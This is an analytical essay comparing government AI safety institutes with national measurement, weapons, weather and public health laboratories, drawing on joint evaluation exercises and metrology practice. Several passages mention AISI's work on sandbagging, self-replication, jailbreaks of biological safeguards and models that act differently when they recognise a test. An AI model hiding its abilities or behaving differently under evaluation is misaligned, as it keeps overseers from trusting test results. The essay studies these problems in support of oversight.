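# Lessons from national laboratories and public science agencies for AI safety institutes

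## Government AI institutes and the older public laboratories

A government AI institute is a state body that tests and studies advanced AI. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up something similar. These institutes are small compared with the field of AI safety research, which ranges from testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, through methods for making models do what people intend, to mathematics that may or may not be useful. Companies, universities and charities also work on all of it. Which of this research should a government institute do?

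People who discuss what a government AI institute should be usually have an older public body in mind, whether or not they name it. Some want it to resemble a standards laboratory, and others a weapons laboratory, a weather service or a public health agency. Governments have run all of these for decades, some for well over a century, so the comparisons can be checked against their record.

### The UK institute in December 2026

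The UK institute began in 2023, when the government set aside £100 million for a small team, soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce, to bring AI researchers into the civil service. That November, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced a new name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better matched a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

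AISI's place in government is changing. It started as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it was an ordinary part of a ministry, not a separate legal body. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT, and under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI was to move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The move has probably happened at least in part, since the Cabinet Office announced AISI's new vice-chair in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November, AISI's website still listed it as part of DSIT, even on the page that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), most likely because the footer was out of date. The Cabinet Office also took charge of AI strategy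 and of getting the civil service to use AI, so AISI's new department, like its old one, promotes the technology that AISI tests.

AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff by the time DSIT (2026) published its annual report in July. The 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for several years, gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Spread evenly, that is £60 million a year over four years or £80 million a year over three. In October 2026 the chancellor added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The yearly increase depends on how many years this money has to cover. The same package put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and will be comparable in size to AISI.

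Much of AISI's work depends on pre-deployment access, which lets an outside body test a model before its developer releases it. AISI has agreements with the major developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and has tested more than 30 models, but no law requires companies to provide this access.

This arrangement was interrupted in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The administration wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received them, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh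 and Camilleri put the gap at 17 days and conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. That seems right, and the cause of the interruption matters as much as its length, because AISI had built its access on good relations with developers and the request came from a foreign government.

AISI also lacks a regulator's powers. In November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026), including no statutory power to obtain models, no duty on companies to report incidents, and no power to halt a release. The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. In that case AISI can advise and publish, but the company makes the decision.

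### What AISI works on

AISI released its research agenda on 6 May 2025 (techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025). It gives priority to the risks of AI-assisted cyber-attacks, loss of human control over AI systems, disruption to society, and AI's influence on people's opinions. According to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*, the agenda also gives growing weight to solutions: alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), control (keeping a system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong), and better safeguards against misuse.

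*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by AISI's then director, describes what the staff did that year. Much of this work was evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Staff built a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself, and tried out ways to detect sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. They ran an experiment on AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants and published it in *Science*. They also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to attack the companies' biological safeguards, and found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

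Other work served people outside the institute. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes now use it. It published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* based on two years of tests, and ran exercises to prepare officials for a crisis. It measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading companies' closed models. In cyber tests, it found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

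The AI Security Institute (AISI) also does research that does not end in a test. Its alignment team works from safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The team sketches such an argument for a promising approach, looks for the steps that nobody can yet support, and tries to restate them as well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. AISI says it does this work because it knows of no technical measure that stays reliable once AI passes human-level generality. It has published a long list of these problems, sorted by discipline, in the hope that outside researchers will take them up, and it pays for some of this work through grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should not become a research funder, because its technical staff are its scarcest asset and others can hand out money. They would rather see it help British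 testing companies become trusted suppliers, and develop research on identifying and tracing the actions of AI agents.

About a hundred specialists at AISI already test models, improve testing methods, track trends, look for weaknesses in safeguards, prepare ministers and support basic theory. AISI has not yet had to choose among these tasks, but with a limited staff it will eventually have to. People who compare it with different older bodies would recommend different priorities.

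### The American centre, and the first wave of institutes

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2023 the Department of Commerce announced its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before and after release. In June 2025 the department replaced the institute with CAISI, also within NIST, and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The department told CAISI to develop voluntary standards, evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assess AI systems from rival countries. CAISI began with no power to license or block a model, so it too started from voluntary cooperation. A British minister confirmed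 in a parliamentary answer that CAISI and AISI work together under a formal agreement (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). AISI also coordinates an international network of such institutes.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the institutes as a new kind of institution with three main functions. They did research, mostly empirical and aimed at particular problems, worked on standards, and helped governments coordinate. The mix varied a good deal. Japan and the United States chose light-touch, voluntary procedures for companies, while the European Union's body set standards that feed into binding regulation. The paper presents its account as a simplified snapshot from 2024, but it still shows that the institutes shared a name when they had not yet settled on a common role.

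### Four kinds of older public body

*Measurement laboratories* exist so that a volt or a kilogram means the same thing to a buyer and a seller. Germany founded the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt in 1887, Britain followed with the National Physical Laboratory in 1900, and the US Congress created the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, in 1901. Their scientists maintain units, calibrate instruments and work out how to measure things that industry has only just begun to make. The laboratories differ in ownership and management. NIST is a federal agency with government employees. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, first managed the National Physical Laboratory. A private contractor later ran it for two decades, and it is now a government-owned company.

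Weapons and energy research produced a different sort of institution, the *mission laboratory*, which takes on one large task for the state. The US Army set up Los Alamos in 1943 to design an atomic bomb and had the University of California manage it. This became the usual American arrangement, in which the government owns and funds the laboratory and a university or company employs the staff. The Department of Energy now owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. Britain used a similar arrangement at its Atomic Weapons Establishment from 1993 until 2021, when it returned the work to public control.

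*Weather services* collect observations and turn them into warnings. The British service, now the Met Office, started in 1854 as a small department of the Board of Trade to make sea voyages safer. In the United States, Congress gave this work to the Army in 1870 because soldiers at scattered posts could take readings at the same hour and telegraph them in. Congress moved it to a civilian bureau two decades later, and today the National Weather Service is part of the Department of Commerce. The Met Office is an executive agency, with its own management but answerable to a minister, and it earns part of its income by selling services.

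*Public health agencies* watch for disease and act on what they find. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) opened in Atlanta in 1946 as the successor to a wartime malaria programme and later took on other infectious diseases. It is a federal agency, but the states hold most legal authority over public health. The British equivalent is the UK Health Security Agency, which ministers formed in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, to replace an earlier body. The central activity of both agencies is surveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of disease reports so that someone can respond.

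### Why a state would do the research itself

Four reasons for state research come up again and again in the histories of these bodies. They apply to AI unevenly.

The oldest economic argument for public funding is that some results can't be sold. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow argued around 1960 that once knowledge is public, anyone can use it without paying, so a company that pays to produce it collects only part of the benefit and will produce too little. Shared methods of measurement are an example, and so is Inspect, which AISI's rivals and imitators can copy for free. But the argument doesn't cover everything AISI does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections of a world market for AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for customers, as high as $276 billion by 2030. Even if the true figure is a fraction of that, companies will pay for routine testing, so the case for public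 money is stronger for developing test methods than for running the same tests repeatedly.

Secrecy is a narrower and probably firmer reason for governments to test models themselves. A tester has to know what works to judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen or a nuclear device is dangerous, and states keep that knowledge classified. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* claims that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security. That is somewhat too strong, since AI companies hire their own biologists and security experts, but a company cannot easily check its experts' judgement against intelligence about real attackers.

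The first reason most people would give is independence from the seller. A developer that tests its own product has an interest in the result, and the UK government added in the same document that developers' safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency. A public institute has no product to sell, but it can still depend on companies that do. AISI tests models because companies let it, and it publishes papers jointly with them. The new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Public ownership alone therefore does not guarantee that an institute is independent, though none of this shows that any finding has been softened.

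The last reason is that some work has to continue for decades, and companies fail, merge and change their plans. A temperature record or a unit of length gains value with each decade that someone maintains it. An institute that ran comparable tests on every generation of models for twenty years would have a record that no developer has reason to produce. So far, AI institutes have not shown much permanence. AISI changed its name after 15 months, and its first parent department lasted less than three and a half years.

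### How far the comparison can be trusted

One problem with learning from the older bodies is survivorship bias. The National Physical Laboratory, NIST and the Met Office are well known partly because they still exist. Even if most surviving laboratories had a founding statute, this would be evidence in favour of statutes only if the laboratories that closed were less likely to have one. Some bodies with statutes did close. Congress created the US Bureau of Mines by statute in 1910, after a series of mining disasters, and its engineers studied explosions and ventilation for about 85 years before Congress closed it in the mid-1990s. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, had a statute from 1972 and lost its funding in 1995. Survival is also only a rough guide to merit. Much of the Bureau's safety research was useful enough for another agency to take over, and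 a laboratory can survive because it employs people in a politically important constituency.

For AI institutes, it is safer to rely on the reason a laboratory practice worked than to expect the same results. For example, when several laboratories independently measure the same object and get different answers, at least one of them has made an error it could not have found alone. This reasoning isn't specific to physics, so it should also apply to AI evaluations, as long as several institutes can access the same model.

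That condition leads to the second problem, which is that private companies hold the objects of study. The Bureau of Standards could buy cement to test, Los Alamos made its own bombs, and nobody needs permission to measure air pressure. Public health is the closest comparison, since the evidence starts with patients and their doctors, and American states report to the CDC voluntarily. But state laws require doctors to report certain diseases. AISI has no comparable law to rely on, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted. A developer can also alter a model after testing and before release.

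Open-weight models are a partial exception. If they trail closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability, an institute that lost all cooperation could still study systems about that far behind, on its own computers for as long as it liked. It would learn a fair amount about what attackers will soon be able to do, but much less about whether the safeguards on OpenAI's or Anthropic's newest model work, and it could not warn of problems before that model's release.

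## The case for a measurement laboratory

Measurement laboratories grew out of a commercial problem. In the 1880s German firms were selling electric lamps, cables and meters to customers who had no independent way to check them. Werner von Siemens, whose company made much of this equipment, gave the state land on the edge of Berlin for a laboratory to serve the whole industry. It became the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, and the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz was its first president. The lighting industry needed a reliable standard of brightness, so the staff measured the radiation from heated cavities more carefully than anyone had before. In 1900 Max Planck used their results to find the law that began quantum theory.

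The American bureau's early work on fire hoses shows that many cities may not adopt a standard that has no legal force. When fire destroyed much of central Baltimore in 1904, many crews from other cities could not connect their hoses to the hydrants. Bureau staff collected more than 600 kinds of hose coupling, and the National Fire Protection Association adopted a single national thread in 1905. Cities did not have to use it, and a century later Seck and Evans (2004) of NIST found it in only 18 of 48 large American cities.

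People who want to model AI institutes on these laboratories think the state should concentrate on measurement that everyone can trust. Companies already build models better than any ministry could, and universities produce plenty of ideas about safety. But a hospital buying an AI system, an insurer pricing its risk and a minister deciding whether it is a concern all need someone other than the seller to tell them what the system can do. A public laboratory can do the measuring, or at least work out how others should do it.

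Such a laboratory also needs little regulatory power. NIST cannot license or ban anything, and companies bring it their products partly because a poor result may lose them a sale but will not shut them down. Measurement may also survive changes of government better than safety policy does, because ministers who disagree about how much risk to accept can still use the same numbers. Recent history gives this some support. The US institute lost the word "safety" from its name but went on testing models inside NIST. The international network of institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes it as having refocused on the science of evaluation.

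### Measurand, traceability and uncertainty

Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, start by defining the measurand, the quantity they intend to measure. For the length of a steel bar, the definition needs to include a temperature, such as 20 °C, because a one-metre bar grows by about a hundredth of a millimetre for each degree of warming. If two laboratories skip this step, their results can differ even when both measure perfectly.

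A measurement is traceable if an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations connects it to a common reference. For example, an inspector checks a shop's scale with test weights, a regional laboratory has checked those weights against more accurate ones, and the chain ends at a national laboratory that maintains the national standard for the kilogram. Each calibration adds some uncertainty, so the final result comes with a stated uncertainty, usually a range wide enough to contain the true value about 95% of the time.

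An interlaboratory comparison tests whether those stated uncertainties are honest. Suppose that a reference laboratory sends the same 100-gram weight to three others. Its own measurement puts the weight 1.2 milligrams above 100 grams, with an uncertainty of 0.3 milligrams. The organisers then score each laboratory with the formula

E = (x − x_ref) / √(U² + U_ref²)

where x is the laboratory's result, x_ref the reference result, and U and U_ref their 95% uncertainties. An absolute value up to 1 counts as agreement.

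| Laboratory | Result (mg above 100 g) | Uncertainty (mg) | E | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.50 = 0.80 | yes |
| B | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.50 = 1.60 | no |
| C | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 / 1.24 = 0.65 | yes |

B and C reported the same weight, but only B failed, because it claimed more precision than it had. C was honest about its precision, but its result is less useful, and a customer who needs a fine measurement would go to A. In 1999 the national laboratories agreed to recognise one another's certificates based on comparisons like this, and they publish the results. Japan therefore accepts a German certificate, and neither country had to set up an international inspectorate.

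### NIST's record with software

A physical weight is a poor analogy for an AI model, but NIST has also tested software for more than thirty years, and that work is closer to what an AI institute would do.

In 1992, text search researchers mostly tested their programs on collections of only a few thousand documents and could rarely compare results. NIST, with support from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) to change this. Every team received the same large body of text and the same list of topics, and sent back the documents its program ranked highest for each topic. NIST pooled the top documents from all the teams, paid assessors to judge which were relevant, and scored every program against those judgements. The next year it wrote new topics and repeated the exercise.

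People often disagree about which documents are relevant to a search. Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested how much this affected evaluations of search programs by having other assessors judge the same documents (*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, 2000). Two assessors' lists of relevant documents typically overlapped by less than half, but the ranking of the programs hardly changed. The scores were therefore fairly reliable for comparing programs, though they meant little as absolute measures.

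NIST later commissioned *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe et al., 2010), which estimated that each dollar NIST and its partners put into TREC had returned between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits to search researchers. It also credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search engines between 1999 and 2009. These estimates rely heavily on researchers' guesses about what they would have done without TREC, which nobody can know very well, and NIST was paying for a study of its own programme. Even so, the programme was cheap, and it would have paid for itself if the true benefit were a third of the lower estimate.

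Face recognition is a harder case, because the results were unwelcome to some of the companies involved. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Ninety-nine developers submitted 189 algorithms as finished programs, which NIST ran on its own computers against 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

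The study distinguished false positives, in which a program takes two people for the same person, from false negatives, in which it fails to recognise one person in two photographs. When the programs compared pairs of photographs, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. They were typically two to five times as common for women as for men. False negatives varied much less, usually by a factor below three. Many programs developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data matter, although the study did not test the cause. A few of the more accurate programs for searching a large database had no detectable gap in false positives.

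The study showed that "face recognition is biased" and "face recognition is fair" were both too crude, and it let buyers look up the figures for a particular product. It worked because it measured a clearly defined quantity (how often a given program, at a given setting, wrongly matches two different people) and because NIST held photographs that the developers had never seen. An AI institute often can't keep its test questions from the developer, because it has to send them to a model that the developer runs.

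### Open contests in cryptography

Cryptographers trust a cipher when many capable people have tried and failed to break it, because no instrument can measure its security directly. NIST organised such an effort to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In 1997 it invited designs to replace a cipher whose keys were by then short enough to guess. It accepted fifteen, from teams in a dozen countries, and the teams spent two years attacking one another's work in public. NIST cut the field to five in 1999 and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. AES now protects a large part of the world's stored data and internet traffic.

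Foreign governments and companies could accept an American standard largely because they had watched the selection and could repeat the analysis. NIST was less open in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that probably had a back door, and its reputation suffered badly.

NIST repeated the method in 2016, when it called for cryptography that could withstand a quantum computer. It accepted 69 submissions for the first round and selected four algorithms in July 2022. It also kept four others for further study, including SIKE, which had attractively small keys and had survived nearly five years of review. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack relied on a theorem in pure mathematics that Ernst Kani had published in 1997.

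SIKE's failure can be read as evidence for or against the contests. NIST had not standardised SIKE, and the main algorithms it had selected rest on different mathematics, so its caution was justified. But specialists had studied SIKE for years and missed a fatal weakness that someone could have found at any time. An AI institute that reports finding no way round a model's safeguards, or no sign of a dangerous ability, could likewise have missed something. More testers and more time make such a report more credible, but neither lets the institute quantify the uncertainty.

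### Three joint tests of AI models

The closest thing AI has to an interlaboratory comparison took place in October and November 2024. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On one test, the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, their scores differed by more than five percentage points, even though each institute gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step.

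The AI safety institutes of Singapore, the United States and Britain shared their code and read through the model's answers together to find out why their scores differed. They had set different limits on answer length, and their programs extracted the final number from the text in different ways. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, against 96.4 ± 0.5 for the United States and 94.8 ± 0.6 for Britain.

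The comparison formula applies here too, with some care. Singapore AISI did not define the ±, but GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and the figures match the standard errors that a test of that size would produce. Doubling them gives roughly a 95% uncertainty. With the American result as the reference, the British score is then

E = (94.8 − 96.4) / √(1.2² + 1.0²) = −1.02

which is just outside agreement. Singapore gave no uncertainty, but a similar estimate puts it at about −3.4 before the correction and −0.1 after it. The formula assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent, and here everyone asked the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard set would have moved all the scores together. The remaining gap between Britain and the United States is probably more real than −1.02 suggests.

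On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 ± 0.3 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 ± 0.4 in Britain's. The same calculation gives Britain an E of −9.4, this time because the teams gave the model different instructions, not because of a bug. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic ones. The American team had therefore measured how well the model can do with help, and the others how well it does when asked plainly, so they had not agreed on what metrologists call the measurand, the quantity to be measured.

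Two larger exercises followed in 2025, but neither was quite the same kind of comparison between laboratories. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of two open-weight models' safeguards in ten languages, for which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran all the tests, and only Japan and Australia repeated any of them, in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, though the difference was within about 10 to 15%, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. Most results came from a single run, and the human graders occasionally judged the same answer differently when they saw it again.

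The third exercise tested agents, which are systems that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. It took place in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Each agent worked through tasks with simulated tools, and two other AI models and a human grader judged whether it had behaved safely. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one AI judge disagreed with the humans about 23% of the time on average, and the other about 28%. The AI judges usually erred by being too lenient. In English the agents passed only about 40% of the time, so grading errors of that size could change the conclusion.

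In the other half, institutes tested two models, E and F, on hacking exercises and varied the settings one at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that most settings mattered less than they had expected. Letting a model produce 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt instead of 2.5 million barely improved its results. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered model E's success but had less effect on model F (the summary on AISI's website swaps the two models).

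The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect on scores. Under the standard instructions, model E solved about 68% of the tasks in Intercode and about 11% of those in Cybench, although both benchmarks are meant to show how well an agent can hack. Chance also played a large part, since model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others at 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks. The agents also hit faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores probably understate what they could do.

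These exercises were small compared with NIST's face recognition trials, and the models were well short of the frontier. Their organisers wanted to learn about methods, and they did. Without the three institutes' 2024 comparison of results, Singapore would have had no obvious reason to doubt its 89.9%. Smaller groups have continued the work. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) jointly tested whether agents leak data in 12 routine office and web tasks, again focusing on how to run such a test.

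### Written practice and the standards for Miami

In July 2026 the network published its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests, and is meant for the outside companies and organisations that will do much of the routine testing.

Much of the advice addresses problems that had come up in the joint tests. Before they start, evaluators should define what they want to measure, called the "measurement construct" in the guidance and the measurand in metrology. They should check that a benchmark is not saturated, with the best models all scoring so high that it no longer separates them. They should also record every setting, label each version of a test, report uncertainty, and check AI judges against human ones on a sample.

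The guidance is most specific about how to draw out a model's best performance without accidentally inflating its score. An evaluator who keeps revising the model's instructions until the score goes up may only be fitting them to those particular questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning the instructions, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. The evaluator should not look at the last set until the final scoring. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

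The guidance lacks some things a measurement laboratory would expect. It sets no tolerance for deciding when two institutes' results agree, whereas E sets one for weights. It sensibly suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, among others, to catch a faulty copy of the model, but this makes the developer's figure part of the reference. It also leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of what a model tends to do, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. These cover most of what worries governments about frontier models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will turn to agents next.

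AISI has since taken on a broader role. In October 2026 it called for better technical practice at the companies themselves, because some risks now appear while a model is still in development. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute does not want to impose requirements but hopes agreed practice could later inform formal standards. It lists the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, as a partner. The government went further on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) said that AISI will publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

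"Standard" has two meanings here. NIST's standards for weights and hardness specify how to measure, as does the network's guidance. The prime minister wants agreement on rules of conduct, under which developers would disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. Measurement can support these rules, since an expert who checks a company needs a reliable test. But a laboratory's authority on how to test a model does not extend to what the company must do about the result. The Baltimore hydrants illustrate the risk of standards that nobody has to follow.

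The American position makes the narrower meaning more likely to succeed in Miami. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Shared test methods need no new body, because the institutes and their network already exist.

### A metre that keeps moving

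Critics of the comparison can point out that a metre stays the same length. Scientists have redefined it several times since 1889, most recently in 1983 by fixing the speed of light, and each time took care that the new metre matched the old one. AI benchmarks last months or a few years. GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably saturated before the institutes used them in 2024, as the institutes acknowledged at the time. Once a test's questions leak into training data, a high score may only mean that the model has seen them. Worse, the gap between Intercode and Cybench suggests that "hacking ability" is not yet a single quantity. On this view, a government laboratory would use its scarce staff to refine tests that will soon be useless.

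Supporters reply that an institute can standardise the procedure even when it has to replace the questions. For TREC, NIST wrote new topics each year but kept the routine of common data, pooled results and independent judges. An institute could also run an old benchmark and its replacement on the same models for a time, to learn how the two sets of scores relate. Examination boards do something similar to keep grades comparable from year to year.

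Metrologists also have long experience with quantities defined only by the procedure used to measure them. A Rockwell hardness test presses a small cone or ball into a piece of steel under a set load and measures how deep it goes. A different load or shape gives a different number, and there is no truer hardness that these numbers approximate. Factories worldwide still rely on Rockwell numbers because everyone follows the same steps and national laboratories supply reference blocks for checking the machines. "The share of these tasks that this model completes, with these tools, these instructions and ten attempts" is the same sort of measurand. The definition is clumsy, but two institutes could agree on it and then compare results.

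This answers the complaint about saturation fairly well, and at least part of the complaint about measurands. It does less to show that the number means anything outside the test. The octane rating of petrol also depends on a procedure, but engineers could check it against real driving. In 1932 they ran cars up a hill in Pennsylvania, found that the laboratory engine did not match what happened on the road, and changed the laboratory test. An institute can do the same for many AI abilities by comparing test scores with how well a model does at real programming or office work. Nobody can run a real-world trial of whether a model might help build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, so testers have to rely on substitutes, and on experts' judgement of how closely those substitutes match the real thing.

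NAAIMES also warns of a problem that does not arise with steel or petrol: a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and it may have picked up on that possibility even if it never mentions it. How to measure this is still an open question. A stricter procedure could make the problem worse, since a standard test is easier to recognise.

A measurement laboratory earns trust by publishing its methods in enough detail for others to repeat them, as NIST did in the AES contest. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible in AI evaluation, with exceptions for dangerous material such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons and details of successful jailbreaks. These exceptions are reasonable, but they affect the tests that governments care about most, and outsiders would have to trust those results without being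 able to repeat the tests.

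## The case for a national security laboratory

Tests of whether a model can help build a weapon are the hardest for a measurement laboratory to publish. Some people conclude that an AI institute should be more like Los Alamos, because only people with access to secret information can assess certain risks.

An outside physicist can check a model's answer about a nuclear device against textbooks, but governments have kept some of the hardest steps secret since the 1940s. An expert who knows those steps can't explain their assessment to the company, since even confirming that an answer is wrong helps narrow down the right one. Public benchmarks are also limited to public material, so a high score mainly shows that a model knows what anyone could look up.

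The United States has employed civilian scientists on secret nuclear weapons work for more than eighty years. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear part of its warheads, and Sandia designs most of the rest. Since 1992, the laboratories have also had to certify these weapons without explosive nuclear tests. An AI safety institute is in a somewhat similar position, because it has to assess the catastrophic abilities of AI models without letting anyone try them out.

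### Government-owned and contractor-operated

Contractors run all three weapons laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* explains that the government sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor manages the daily work. AT&T's manufacturing arm was the first to run Sandia, in 1949. Lockheed Martin took over in 1993, and a subsidiary of Honeywell replaced it in 2017.

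These laboratories belong to a wider class of contractor-run centres. In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), the Congressional Research Service counts 41 such centres, which together did more than $31 billion of federally funded research in the 2024 financial year. An agency may set one up only if neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet the need as effectively. The centre gets unusual access to government secrets and companies' proprietary data. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest, tell its sponsor everything it does, and never use what it learns to compete with companies for federal research contracts.

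Contracts last up to five years, but agencies can renew them, and one energy laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. Most federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply. This freedom is limited in practice. The Galvin report of 1995 and a commission in 2015 both criticized the Department of Energy for micromanaging its laboratories.

The rules on proprietary data at federally funded research and development centres would suit an AI institute. A developer may reasonably worry that an evaluator will leak its methods or become a rival, and these centres have decades of practice in handling such concerns. NIST already sponsors one. Finding an operator would be harder than it was in 1949, when AT&T, which did not sell nuclear weapons, agreed to run Sandia. Many of the companies that could run a frontier AI laboratory sell AI or invest in it, so a university or a non-profit would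 be a safer choice.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* says that contractor status largely protects scientists from political pressure. This is the laboratory's own account, and its sponsor still controls the budget.

### A rival in California

Los Alamos had no American competitor for its first nine years. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, Edward Teller and other physicists argued that it was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The government opened a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), Livermore's job was to pursue different designs, partly to reduce the risk that one group of designers would share blind spots.

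Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954. Scientists at the older Los Alamos National Laboratory were gleeful, by the laboratory's own account, because the press had wrongly credited Livermore with the first hydrogen bomb. Livermore's designs began to work in 1955. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War and made warheads small enough for submarine-launched missiles. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on their joint history, cites an informal rule against duplicating each other's work as one influence on their strategies.

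The rivalry also exposed mistakes. Livermore researchers developed a concept for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion and ran preliminary tests. Los Alamos then showed that the concept was infeasible. Livermore's own staff might have found the flaw eventually, but they had less reason to look.

A second laboratory is expensive. Livermore now employs nearly 10,000 people and costs about $3.7 billion a year, while AISI has little more than a hundred technical staff. Splitting AISI in two would leave both halves too small. A cheaper option would be for AISI and CAISI to test the same model separately, with different methods, and compare results only at the end.

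### Stockpile stewardship

The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. The tests showed when a design had failed, though not always why. The National Academies describe a nuclear test as, in a sense, the ultimate "peer review". When the government stopped testing in 1992, the laboratories needed another way to find out whether ageing warheads still worked. They developed one under the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which the Department of Energy set up in 1993.

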